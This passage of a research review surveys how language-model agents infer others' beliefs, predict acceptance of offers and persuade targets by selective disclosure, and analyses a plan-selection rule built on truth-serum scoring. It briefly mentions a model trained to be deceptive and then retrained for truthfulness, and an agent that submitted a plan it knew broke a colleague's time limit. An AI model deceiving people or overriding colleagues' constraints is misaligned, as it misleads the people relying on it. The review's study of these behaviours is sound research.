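A language model turns each message into a simple signal, such as a preference for one issue. The probability of that signal under a hypothesis is the issue's share of the total weight. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the first gives cost a weight of 0.5 while the second gives it 0.2. If the party says that cost matters to it, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. If the party then makes an offer that is twice as probable under the second hypothesis, the probability of the first falls to 0.5/0.9, or about 56%.

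Konishi and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 in six-party negotiations over a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals met every party's minimum. The table shows the errors in the leading party's estimates and the agreement rates from 500 negotiations in which every party used the method.

| Method | Mean squared error | All six parties agree |
|---|---|---|
| Offers and conversation | 159 | 62% |
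| Offers only | 189 | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 estimates the scores directly | 163 | 32% |
| No explicit estimates | not measured | 37% |

Accuracy about preferences was evidently a poor guide to whether the parties would agree in these results. GPT-4.1's direct estimates were almost as accurate as the full method's, but the parties reached agreement about half as often. Estimates from offers alone had larger errors, yet the parties reached agreement much more often. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did well because it was about equally accurate for all the parties, but that doesn't explain the second row, where the errors ranged from 112 for one party to 324 for another.

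The method also assumes that the parties are broadly truthful, and it doesn't estimate their minimums. Rejections could provide evidence about both preferences and limits, but they are ambiguous. A workflow in *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) updates an agent's beliefs about its opponent's valuations after each rejection. It rules out valuations under which the offer was fair and the opponent could not hope for a better one. But as implemented, it assigns a rejection the same probability whether the offer was unfair or the opponent was holding out for more, so a rejection doesn't help tell the two apart.

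### From beliefs to actions

A model can state a good estimate of someone's preferences without using it when it acts. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on negotiations between people dividing food, water and firewood. At every turn, the model gave a probability for each of the six ways the other person might rank these goods. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.114, compared with 0.139 for treating all six rankings as equally likely. A prompted model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.194, which is worse than treating them as equally likely.

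Cui and Lin then replaced the smaller model's stated beliefs with the correct order just before it chose what to do. This changed its action or bid on only 1.5% of turns, and replacing them with a wrong order changed it on 1.8%. The model had learned to report beliefs and to negotiate, but its stated beliefs had almost no influence on how it negotiated.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, measured separately how well 13 models infer another agent's hidden values and how well they use what they know about them. Each model bargained over a single price with a program whose price limit, urgency and bargaining stance were hidden. The researchers knew the program's rules, so they could calculate a near-optimal strategy and measure how far short of it each model fell. In one condition they gave the model the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the hidden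 values, and in another they gave it the true values. The table shows how much of the shortfall each kind of information removed.

| Model | Exact probabilities | True values instead | Shortfall remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | a further 130% | none |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | a further 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | a further 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | a further 8% | 98% |

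(Opus 4.7 could remove more than all of its shortfall because the reference strategy is only an approximation.)

GPT-4o-mini could hardly use the true values even when it had them. The stronger models used them well but gained little from probabilities, so their difficulty was acting under uncertainty. Better inference didn't guarantee better bargaining. Grok 4.20 had the smallest error about the hidden values but captured 60% of the available surplus, while Opus 4.6 had a slightly larger error and captured 69%.

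These results seem to contradict those of Cosentino and colleagues, whose agents gained little from knowing the other side's priorities. Differences between the models may explain part of the discrepancy, but the agents also received very different information. Zhang and colleagues revealed an exact price limit, and their program never accepts an offer beyond it, so a model that knows the limit can predict many of the program's rejections with certainty. Cosentino and colleagues revealed only a rough ranking of ten terms, which leaves most of the verdict unknown.

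Representing stated preferences, inferring hidden ones, and using either are therefore separate abilities, and testing one provides little evidence about the others.

### Predicting whether a particular offer will be accepted

The simplest test of acceptance is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. People often reject unfair splits even though doing so costs them money. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) compared human acceptance rates with those of simulated responders for offers from 0 to 10. The smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer. The comparison tests whether a model can reproduce how often people accept an offer, which is easier than predicting what one particular responder will do.

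Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. They instructed each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, and sometimes prompted it to reason about the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions before acting. Fair proposers paired with fair responders always reached agreement. The researchers measured how closely the players followed human norms but didn't score the players' predictions of each other. They report that reasoning about the other player brought behaviour closer to those norms, but most effects of the reasoning method didn't hold up in a second analysis that allowed for similarities between related games.

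Cui and Lin scored predicted acceptances using F1, which combines the share of predicted acceptances that were right with the share of actual acceptances the model predicted. Their models scored between 0.90 and 0.95. But each model's prompt included the priorities of the person it was predicting, so this is closer to a true-memory control than to a prediction from hidden preferences. Good estimates of the other person's priorities didn't improve the score, which was 0.897 with them and 0.926 when the model treated all six possible priority orders as equally likely.

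The most direct evidence comes from Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*. They predicted whether unfamiliar agents would accept specific offers in two games, dividing a sum and negotiating the price of an item. Student teams built the 91 agents for a competition, using Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite with their own prompts and rules. The predictor saw the offers and the conversation, but no private values.

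Shapira and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted offer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5. In the price negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.49 when it had seen none of an agent's earlier games, 0.68 when it had seen two, and 0.79 when it had seen sixteen. Sharing a model family with the agents evidently wasn't enough to predict their verdicts, but seeing their earlier games helped a great deal.

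A statistical model trained on other agents' decisions did better, with an AUC of up to 0.85 after sixteen games. It relied mainly on the offers and the rules of the game. Removing these from one version of the model lowered its AUC from 0.83 to 0.62, while removing its general summary of the conversation lowered it only to 0.82. AUC measures only how well the predictions rank offers, so a predictor could score well and still misjudge how many offers an agent would accept.

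## Results when agents have private observations or memories

The Planner and the Diagnoser disagree about the plan only because one of them remembers a failed fetch. To study disagreements caused by differences in information, researchers give each agent some of the facts. They then measure different things: what an agent thinks another believes, how well it predicts how another will read a message, whether it can change another's choice, or only how well the team performs.

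### From answering questions about beliefs to producing them

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this kind. People leave and rejoin a conversation, and the model answers questions about who knows what. The model has read the whole conversation, so when it judges what a person knows, it has to leave out whatever the others said while that person was away.

ExploreToM (2024) automatically generates stories in which characters enter and leave rooms, change objects and text each other about what happened. It searches for stories that are difficult for models, and in some settings GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9%.

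Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the task in these stories. A model gets a list of beliefs that the characters should end up with, and it must produce them by moving people and objects. For example, to make Liam believe that a mug is in the kitchen when it is really in the office, the model can put Liam in the kitchen with the mug, send him out, and then move the mug to the office. Harder tasks combine up to three goals or involve second-order beliefs.

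Every task also had a question-and-answer version. The model read a story in which the characters had acquired the right beliefs, and it passed if it answered every question about them correctly. The table shows the results for five of the six models on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered all the questions | Produced all the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
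| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |

Four leading models of 2025 answered most of the questions correctly, although these stories were probably easier than ExploreToM's because nobody had searched for hard ones. Three of the four did much worse when they had to act to produce the beliefs. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but often succeeded on different tasks. In 74 tasks it produced the right beliefs but failed the questions, and in 62 it did the reverse. So even for GPT-5, a correct answer about a belief was weak evidence that it could bring that belief about.

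Slater and colleagues also tested 40 people, after screening out those who failed two simple tasks. The participants did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and worse than GPT-5. But their success varied less than GPT-5's when the same tasks were given a different setting, for example a hospital instead of a hotel.

The model in these tasks decides what every character sees, so it never has to infer what is in a memory it can't read. In this way it is like the Executor, which has the full history. The characters also remember everything they see and go wherever the model sends them. An agent that can mislead Liam about a mug might therefore still wrongly assume that the Diagnoser remembers a failure that is no longer in the Diagnoser's memory.

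### Beliefs about an opponent's hidden cards

In a card game, an opponent's moves reveal something about their hidden hand. In Kuhn poker, two players each get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Before any bets, a player with the queen knows that the opponent is equally likely to have the jack or the king. In one equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own), the opponent always bets with the king and bets one time in three with the jack, as a bluff. If the opponent bets, the probability of the king rises to $1/(1 + 1/3)$, or 75%, by Bayes' rule.

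Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three fairly small models play Kuhn poker and four other games with hidden information. The models were Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. After each move, a separate call asked the model how likely it considered each possible hidden state of the opponent, such as each card it might hold. The researchers compared the stated probabilities $\hat b$ with the Bayesian answer $\mu$ for an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy, using the distance

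$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|\hat b(x) - \mu(x)\right|.$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have nothing in common. In the example, a player that still gives each card a 50% probability after the bet has a distance of 0.25.

| Belief | Average distance from the Bayesian answer |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| The models' stated beliefs | 0.250 to 0.288 |
| Starting belief, never updated | 0.17 to 0.23 |

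The models closed between 16% and 29% of the gap between a uniform guess and the Bayesian answer. They would have done better to ignore the opponent's moves and keep the starting belief, which beats a uniform guess, presumably because a player's own cards exclude some hands. The models sometimes assigned probability to states that the Bayesian answer rules out, so some of the error may not come from how they interpreted the moves.

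The Bayesian answer is exact for only one of the four opponents the models faced. Another opponent always bet, whatever it held, so its bets carried no information and a model should have kept its starting belief. A model that did so would have lost points. Scoring the models this way still seems fair, because the prompt for the beliefs included an instruction to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit. The scores therefore measure how well a model reasons about an ideal opponent, and provide little evidence of whether it could learn the habits of a real one.

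For the same reason, the effect of memory is hard to interpret. When the models also received a summary and a transcript of earlier hands, their stated beliefs moved further from the Bayesian answer, with the gap for Qwen growing from 0.25 to 0.30. The longer prompt may have confused the models, or they may have picked up something true about the opponent that the scoring counts as an error.

Kingston and colleagues also checked whether each move was a best response to the model's stated belief. Where a model's moves depended at least partly on what it saw, Qwen's matched its beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's 4 points less often. The prompt for the move didn't describe the opponent, so a model may have been assuming a different opponent when it moved. The three models are small and not trained for long reasoning, and the researchers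 make no claim about other models. Still, asking one of these models for its beliefs would have given another agent little help in predicting its next move.

### Predicting how a colleague will read a hint

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They have to play cards in the right order, and they can spend a limited supply of tokens on hints about the colour or number of a teammate's cards. A player who hints that two cards are red may mean that the teammate should play one of them now, and the teammate has to work that out without seeing the cards.

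*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models in five-player games. For each hint, the hinter wrote down its reason and its prediction of how the recipient would interpret the hint, and the recipient wrote down its actual interpretation. Another language model then rated how well that interpretation matched the hinter's reason (the first-order score) and the hinter's prediction (the second-order score). The first-order score measures how well the recipient understood the hint. All scores below, including game scores, are on a 100-point scale.

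| Model | Game score | First-order score | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0 | 87.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.6 | 83.8 | 72.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.3 | 84.5 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9 | 82.3 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.2 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5 | 62.0 | 20.7 |

The second-order score resembles a test of whether an agent can predict another's verdict on a plan. One agent predicts the judgement of another that has different information, and the study compares the prediction with the actual judgement. But the judgement is about what a hint means, and judgements of plans might be easier or harder to predict.

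Liang and colleagues don't compare the predictions with a baseline, but one can be worked out from their scores. A hinter could assume that its colleague will understand the hint exactly as intended, and give its own reason as the prediction. The rater would then compare the same two statements as for the first-order score, so the hinter's second-order score should equal its colleague's first-order score. All 14 models scored lower than that. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 68.3, when it could apparently have scored about 87 this way. Some of the gap may come from differences in wording that the rater penalised, but the scores still give no evidence that the models' predictions were better than this baseline.

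Across the 14 models, the game score correlated at 0.76 with the first-order score and at 0.58 with the second-order score. Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a colleague's hint matters more for collaboration than predicting how the colleague will understand one's own. They may be right, but with 14 models the difference between the correlations could be due to chance. More capable models will also tend to score higher on all three measures. Llama-3.3-70B understood hints about as well as Qwen3-8B and was better at predicting interpretations, but its game score was less than a third as high.

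### Choosing what to reveal

Planning theory of mind is the ability to work out what would change another agent's beliefs, and so its behaviour, and then to act on that. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with a game called MindGames. A persuader and a target consider three proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows five. The persuader can't lie, and it wins if the target chooses the proposal the persuader favours.

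The difficulty is that telling the target everything also fails. In the example below, the target adds up the effects it knows about, counting a good effect as 1 and a bad one as −1. (The numbers are invented, but every game has this structure.)

| What the target knows | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five effects it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also a good effect of A and a bad effect of C | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
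| All nine effects | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

A persuader that wants the target to choose A has to mention exactly the right two effects and say nothing about B. To find those effects, it needs to know what the target already knows and values, and predict which proposal the target would choose after each possible message. That choice is a verdict on the proposals, so the persuader comes close to using a verdict prediction.

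The target was a program that always chose the best proposal according to its values and current knowledge. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. The persuader could see the target's knowledge and values in one condition and had to ask about them in the other. A persuader that revealed six effects at random would win about 7.5% of the time.

People won 29% of their games when the target's information was hidden, 11 percentage points more than OpenAI's o1-preview. When the information was visible, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with OpenAI's later model o3 and found the same pattern, with o3 winning 6% of its games when the information was hidden and 65% when it was visible.

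The visible condition is much like a true-memory control, except that it measures success at persuasion. Both models could evidently use a target's information to choose a message, at least when the target followed a simple rule, but they failed when they had to get the information first.

The transcripts show why. The game is lost once the target knows too much. With the target's information hidden, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values 4.7 times per game and revealed 5.3 effects, while people asked 6.1 times and revealed 2.5. Similarly, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 effects in its first message, before it could have learned anything about the target.

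Moore and colleagues also tested changes to the instructions, playing 20 games with each version. Hinting that the persuader might ask about preferences did not help. But when o1-preview had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking a question and revealing an effect, it won 80% of its games, about the same share as when it could see the answers. This suggests that it could plan with hidden information once the format made asking an obvious option.

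The 2025 study presents the results as a sign that models lack the causal understanding of other minds that people have. In 2026, Moore and colleagues still favour that explanation, but add that limits on multi-step planning, or a poor fit with a target that volunteers so little, could produce the same results. The 80% result makes these alternatives more plausible, because changing the format shouldn't give a model an understanding it lacks. People also didn't do better when they could see the target's information, so a low score in the visible condition doesn't show that a persuader can't model the target.

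The 2026 study then replaced the program with people, who played targets with assigned values. With the information hidden, o3 won 51% of its games against them, and human persuaders won 34%. The researchers excluded 182 of 413 games because the target's first choice didn't fit its assigned values, which left only about 40 games for each percentage. When the targets were people acting on their own values, o3 again did better than human persuaders, though the difference was clear only when o3 could see information about the targets.

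A model that almost never persuaded the program could persuade people quite often. Moore and colleagues suggest that people cooperate more than the program and respond to rhetoric. If so, an agent may get its plans accepted because it argues well for them, without knowing how its colleagues would have judged them. Its success rate would then be a poor measure of how well it predicts their verdicts.

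### Decisions by a whole team

Agents on a cooperative team can tell each other what they have seen. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. In one task, two agents plan a menu, and each knows about some of the ingredients and how one of the two guests rates the dishes. In another, three agents divide up jobs, and each knows only its own resources and part of the shared ones. The agents talk for up to six rounds, and each can accept or reject the current proposal. In the job task, one agent leads and makes the final decision.

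The score is the value of the final decision as a percentage of the best possible value, and a decision that breaks a constraint scores 0. The researchers compared the team with a single agent that had everyone's information and decided at once. On the menu task, GPT-5.1 scored 95.6 as a team and 96.7 as a single agent. GPT-4.1-mini scored 12.1 as a team and 94.6 as a single agent. It could therefore plan a good menu when it had all the information, but not when the information was divided between two copies of it.

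For the job task, the researchers also ran teams in which every agent had all the information. These results are for agents without calculation tools.

| Model | Team, divided information | Single agent, all information | Team, all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

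The agents discuss the plan in both kinds of team, so the difference between those two columns shows how much dividing the information lowers performance. The drop ranges from 5 points for GPT-4.1-mini to 34 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Discussion itself helped, since every model did better as a fully informed team than as a single agent. In one case, a single agent noticed that a plan exceeded a colleague's time limit and submitted it anyway. On the same task, a team rejected such plans because it asked the agents for their actual verdicts, and each agent checked the proposal against its own limits.

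Each agent also estimated the full state of the world, including the parts that only others could see. On both versions of the menu task, agents that overestimated more of the ingredients tended to fall further behind the single agent. But these errors explained only about 8% of the variation in that gap on one version and 4% on the other.

HiddenBench (2025) also tests groups whose members each hold part of the evidence. It builds on the "hidden profile" experiments in psychology, in which the facts that everyone has favour the wrong option. The group can find the right option only if members share the facts that only they have. Such a benchmark scores the group's answer, so a wrong answer could mean either that nobody mentioned a crucial fact or that somebody did and the others ignored it.

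Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether writing down predictions about each other helps agents. Three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city, and they rely on each other's messages to learn about districts they can't observe. All three can read the messages, but each agent's reasoning stays in its private memory. In some runs, the agents wrote down what they expected their colleagues to do. In others, they wrote down their own beliefs about the city, and a logic program checked these for contradictions. Other runs included both additions or neither. The score was the health of the districts at the end.

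The effects differed between models. GPT-4o did well in every version. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved when it had both additions. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it only wrote predictions about its colleagues, and got worse when it also wrote down its own beliefs. Kostka and Chudziak report that the weaker models often predicted their colleagues wrongly and then coordinated badly. This is plausible, but they didn't score the predictions or run formal significance tests, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier. A team might also improve because writing predictions makes its agents think longer, even if the predictions are wrong.

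### What each study measured

| Study | What an agent could not see | What the study scored | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FANToM* | for each character, what the others said while it was away | answers about who knows what | belief |
| Slater and colleagues | for each character, events in other rooms | the beliefs the characters ended up with | belief |
| Kingston and colleagues | the opponent's hidden state | stated probabilities, and the model's own moves | belief and action |
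| Liang and colleagues | its own cards | interpretations of hints, predictions of them, and the game score | belief and team result |
| Moore and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | the target's knowledge and values | the proposal the target chose | verdict, but no prediction of it |
| *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* | its colleagues' information | the value of the decision, and estimates of resources | team result and belief |
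| HiddenBench | facts that only one other member had | the group's answer | team result |
| Kostka and Chudziak | distant districts and its colleagues' reasoning | the health of the city | team result |

None of these studies compares predicted verdicts on plans with actual verdicts when the agents have different private memories. The Hanabi study compares a prediction with another agent's judgement, but about a hint rather than a plan. Shapira and colleagues compared predicted with actual acceptances in the bargaining games of the previous section, but there the predictor lacked the agents' private values, not their memories. EPC-AW's published results measure task success, not the accuracy of predicted verdicts.

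MindGames would need only a small change to fill this gap. Before the persuader sends each message, the tester could ask it which proposal the target would choose now and which it would choose after reading the message. The program's rule gives the correct answer to both questions. The condition in which the persuader sees the target's knowledge and values would then serve as a true-memory control. The tester could also see whether the persuader predicted wrongly in the games it lost, or predicted correctly but failed to use the prediction.

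## Choosing a plan by comparing actual and predicted verdicts

EPC-AW uses its predictions without first checking whether they are right. In every round, the three agents produce 27 scores and 54 predictions for the Planner's nine candidate plans. A formula turns these into one number per plan, and the Executor carries out the plan with the highest number.

### The selection rule

With $n$ agents, agent $i$ first averages the scores it predicts for its colleagues:

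$$p_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_{i \to j}(\pi).$$

It then takes the (natural) logarithm of its own score and subtracts the logarithm of this average:

$$s_i(\pi) = \log v_i(\pi) - \log p_i(\pi).$$

The difference is positive when the agent likes the plan more than it expects its colleagues to, and negative when it likes the plan less. Because of the logarithms, only ratios matter, so a 4 against a predicted 2 counts as much as a 2 against a predicted 1. The plan's result is the average over all agents,

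$$C(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i(\pi),$$

and the plan with the highest $C$ wins.

In the running example, the Planner and the Executor remember a failed fetch from the publisher's site and give the plan a 2, while the Diagnoser gives it a 4. If every prediction were correct, the calculation would look like this.

| Agent | Own score | Predicted for its colleagues | Average prediction | $s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
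| Planner | 2 | 2 and 4 | 3 | −0.405 |
| Executor | 2 | 2 and 4 | 3 | −0.405 |
| Diagnoser | 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0.693 |

The plan's result is the average of the last column, about −0.039. Wang and colleagues read a high result as a sign that agents with different information consistently favour the plan. They call it a heuristic and don't claim that it shows whether the plan will work.

### The Bayesian truth serum

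The idea of comparing answers with predicted answers comes from survey research. A survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions has no way to check what they say. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, describe a method for such questions that Prelec proposed in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also estimate what percentage of people will give each answer. Every answer then gets the score

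$$\log \frac{\text{share of respondents who gave it}}{\text{geometric mean of the shares they predicted}}.$$

If 40% admit to exaggerating and the geometric mean of the predictions is 30%, everyone who answered yes scores log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. An answer scores well when it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

This scoring method rewards honesty because people's own answers affect their predictions of other people's answers. Someone who has exaggerated will usually give a higher estimate of how common the habit is than someone who hasn't. She expects people who haven't exaggerated to guess too low and bring the average prediction below her own estimate, so she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. Someone who has never exaggerated expects the same of "no", so both expect to score best by telling the truth.

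The method works only if people do something close to projecting their own answers onto others. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which students who were willing to wear a "Repent" sign around campus thought more of their fellow students would do it than unwilling students did. Psychologists first described this as an egocentric mistake, but others later argued that it can be reasonable, since a person's own answer is a sample of one from the group.

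The proof that honest answers score best assumes that people start from the same beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and take part in large numbers. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these conditions, so they tested the method on questionnaires in which a third of the items, such as historical names, were invented. In one experiment with 133 people, those whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than a control group, even when they also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

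EPC-AW's formula has the same shape. The average of several logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so the plan's result can also be written as

$$C(\pi) = \log \frac{\text{geometric mean of the agents' scores}}{\text{geometric mean of their average predictions}}.$$

But the proof does not apply to EPC-AW, because it shows only that a respondent earns the most by answering honestly, not that the highest-scoring answer is the best one. EPC-AW's agents also earn nothing for their scores, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge when they distinguish their system from these methods.

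A later method, published by Prelec and two colleagues in 2017, is closer to what EPC-AW does because it picks an answer. It chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than predicted, over the majority's. Suppose 65% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but people predict on average that 75% will say so. The method then picks "no", because 35% of people gave that answer and the average prediction was 25%. "No" is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect many others to get it wrong, whereas people who answer "yes" see little reason for anyone to disagree.

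### Two uses with language models

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied the surprisingly popular rule to groups of language models answering multiple-choice questions. They used many of the models' earlier answers to estimate how likely one model is to choose an option when another has chosen a given option, rather than asking the models for predictions. These estimates don't require an answer key.

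Ai and colleagues study a rule that favors answers chosen more often than predicted. They prove that, for a finite group of models that differ in ability and do no worse than guessing, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under this rule than under majority voting. A smaller expected lead doesn't always mean more wrong answers, but it is a bad sign. They explain that the rule was designed to correct biases shared by a crowd, and that capable models have less of such bias. They also propose an inverse version of the rule, which provably has an advantage over majority voting and beat it in their experiments. The original rule can therefore do worse than a simple vote, depending on what kind of mistakes the group makes.

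The Bayesian truth serum belongs to a family of methods called *peer prediction*, which judge a report by its relation to other people's reports when nobody knows the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer $A_t$ is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer $A_s$. The author of $A_s$ earns

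$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

If the expert raises its estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, the author's score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. An informative answer should help the expert more than a deceptive or empty one. When all the participants and experts share the same starting beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. This also holds approximately for agents with different starting beliefs if the groups are large and varied enough.

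Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters in this way after earlier training had made it deceptive. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. When small models instead directly judged the answers of deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, they did worse than random guessing.

In this method, the expert predicts answers that participants actually gave, and it gets its own score for how well it predicts them. EPC-AW's formula never compares a prediction about a colleague with that colleague's score.

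Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, also compare each model with its peers, including models with private information, but they compare the models' accuracy after the correct answer is known. EPC-AW has to choose a plan before the outcome is known, and the outcomes of the eight plans it rejects remain unknown.

### What the rule does when the predictions are right

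Wang and colleagues do not examine how their rule depends on the accuracy of the predictions. The following analysis is this report's own and is based on their published equations. Their released code may behave differently, for example when plans tie.

Suppose every prediction is correct. Then $p_i$ is the average of the colleagues' real scores, and an average is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers:

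$$\log p_i \ge \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\log v_j.$$

Add up this inequality for all the agents. Each agent's score appears on the right $n-1$ times, always divided by $n-1$, so the right-hand sides add up to the sum of $\log v_j$ over all agents. The average predictions therefore have logarithms that add up to at least as much as those of the scores, and $C$ can't be above zero. It equals zero only if each agent's colleagues agree with one another. With three or more agents, this means that everyone gives the same score. (With two agents, $C$ is always zero.)

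When the predictions are accurate, the rule prefers plans on which the agents agree, as intended. But it ignores whether they agree that the plan is good. A plan that all three agents score 1 ties with a plan that all three score 5, and the equations don't break the tie. A plan with scores of 4, 4 and 5 gets −0.004, so it ranks below the plan that everyone scores 1.

The rule also treats a lone objector and a lone supporter alike. If two agents give the score $a$ and the third gives $b$, the result is

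$$C = \frac{2}{3}\log\frac{\sqrt{ab}}{(a+b)/2},$$

which stays the same when $a$ and $b$ trade places. Scores of 2, 2 and 4 give −0.039, and so do scores of 4, 4 and 2.

### What prediction errors do

Let $a_i$ be the average score that agent $i$'s colleagues actually give. The result then splits into two parts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\frac{v_i}{a_i} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\frac{a_i}{p_i}.$$

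The left part is the result the plan would get with perfect predictions, so with three or more agents it is never above zero. The right part comes from prediction errors, and it is positive when the agents, on balance, underestimate their colleagues' scores. A plan can therefore get a positive result only if some predictions are wrong. The table shows invented cases with three agents.

| Scores and predictions | Disagreement | Errors | Result |
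|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 and 4, all predictions correct | −0.039 | 0 | −0.039 |
| 2, 2 and 4, each agent predicts its own score | −0.039 | 0.039 | 0 |
| 1, 1 and 5, all predictions correct | −0.196 | 0 | −0.196 |
| All score 5, each predicts 4 for the others | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| All score 3, each predicts 2 for the others | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| All score 2, each predicts 1 for the others | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

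If the agents project completely, every plan gets zero and the rule can't choose between them.

When some predictions are too low, the errors easily outweigh the disagreement. Scores of 1, 1 and 5 produce the largest disagreement penalty possible with three agents on this scale. If all the agents underestimate their colleagues' scores by one point, the plan gains more than that penalty, whether its scores are high or low. The same error also has a larger effect at the bottom of the scale, so in the table the plan that everyone scores 2 beats the one that everyone scores 5.

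Prediction errors can change which plan wins only if they are larger for some plans than for others. If the agents underestimated every plan's score by a fifth, every result would rise by the same amount and the winner wouldn't change.

Some prediction errors would help. Suppose the Planner and the Executor correctly predict that the Diagnoser will give the plan a 4, while the Diagnoser, unaware of the failed fetch, predicts 4 for both of them. The plan then gets −0.270, a much clearer warning than the −0.039 it would get if every prediction were correct. Such errors also help with good news. Suppose one agent has learned that a source is available again, so it scores a plan 5 and correctly predicts that its two colleagues will score it 3. If they both assume that everyone agrees with them, the plan gets 0.170.

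This is the Philadelphia pattern, in which only the informed know what the others are missing. It is probably the best argument for a rule of this form. But it requires informed agents to ignore what their colleagues don't know when predicting their verdicts, and EPC-AW's agents keep their own memories when they predict.

### One memory on both sides of the comparison

According to the published equations, an agent's own score and its predictions of colleagues' scores use the same inputs except for the role description. Comparing them therefore measures how much the score changes when the agent takes on a colleague's role. Wang and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of whether a plan's evaluation remains stable under different information, but each agent's memory is the same in both cases.

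If the role descriptions have no effect on the scores, every plan therefore ties at zero. If they do have an effect, the rule can pick the wrong plan even when the roles work in a simple way. Suppose the Diagnoser's role description makes the model take one point off any plan. One candidate plan is to fetch the report from the publisher's site, and another is to look in a university archive, about which nobody remembers anything bad. (The numbers are invented.)

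| Plan | Agent | Own score | Predicted for its colleagues | $s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's site | Planner | 2 | 2 and 1 | 0.288 |
| Publisher's site | Executor | 2 | 2 and 1 | 0.288 |
| Publisher's site | Diagnoser | 3 | 4 and 4 | −0.288 |
| University archive | Planner | 4 | 4 and 3 | 0.134 |
| University archive | Executor | 4 | 4 and 3 | 0.134 |
| University archive | Diagnoser | 3 | 4 and 4 | −0.288 |

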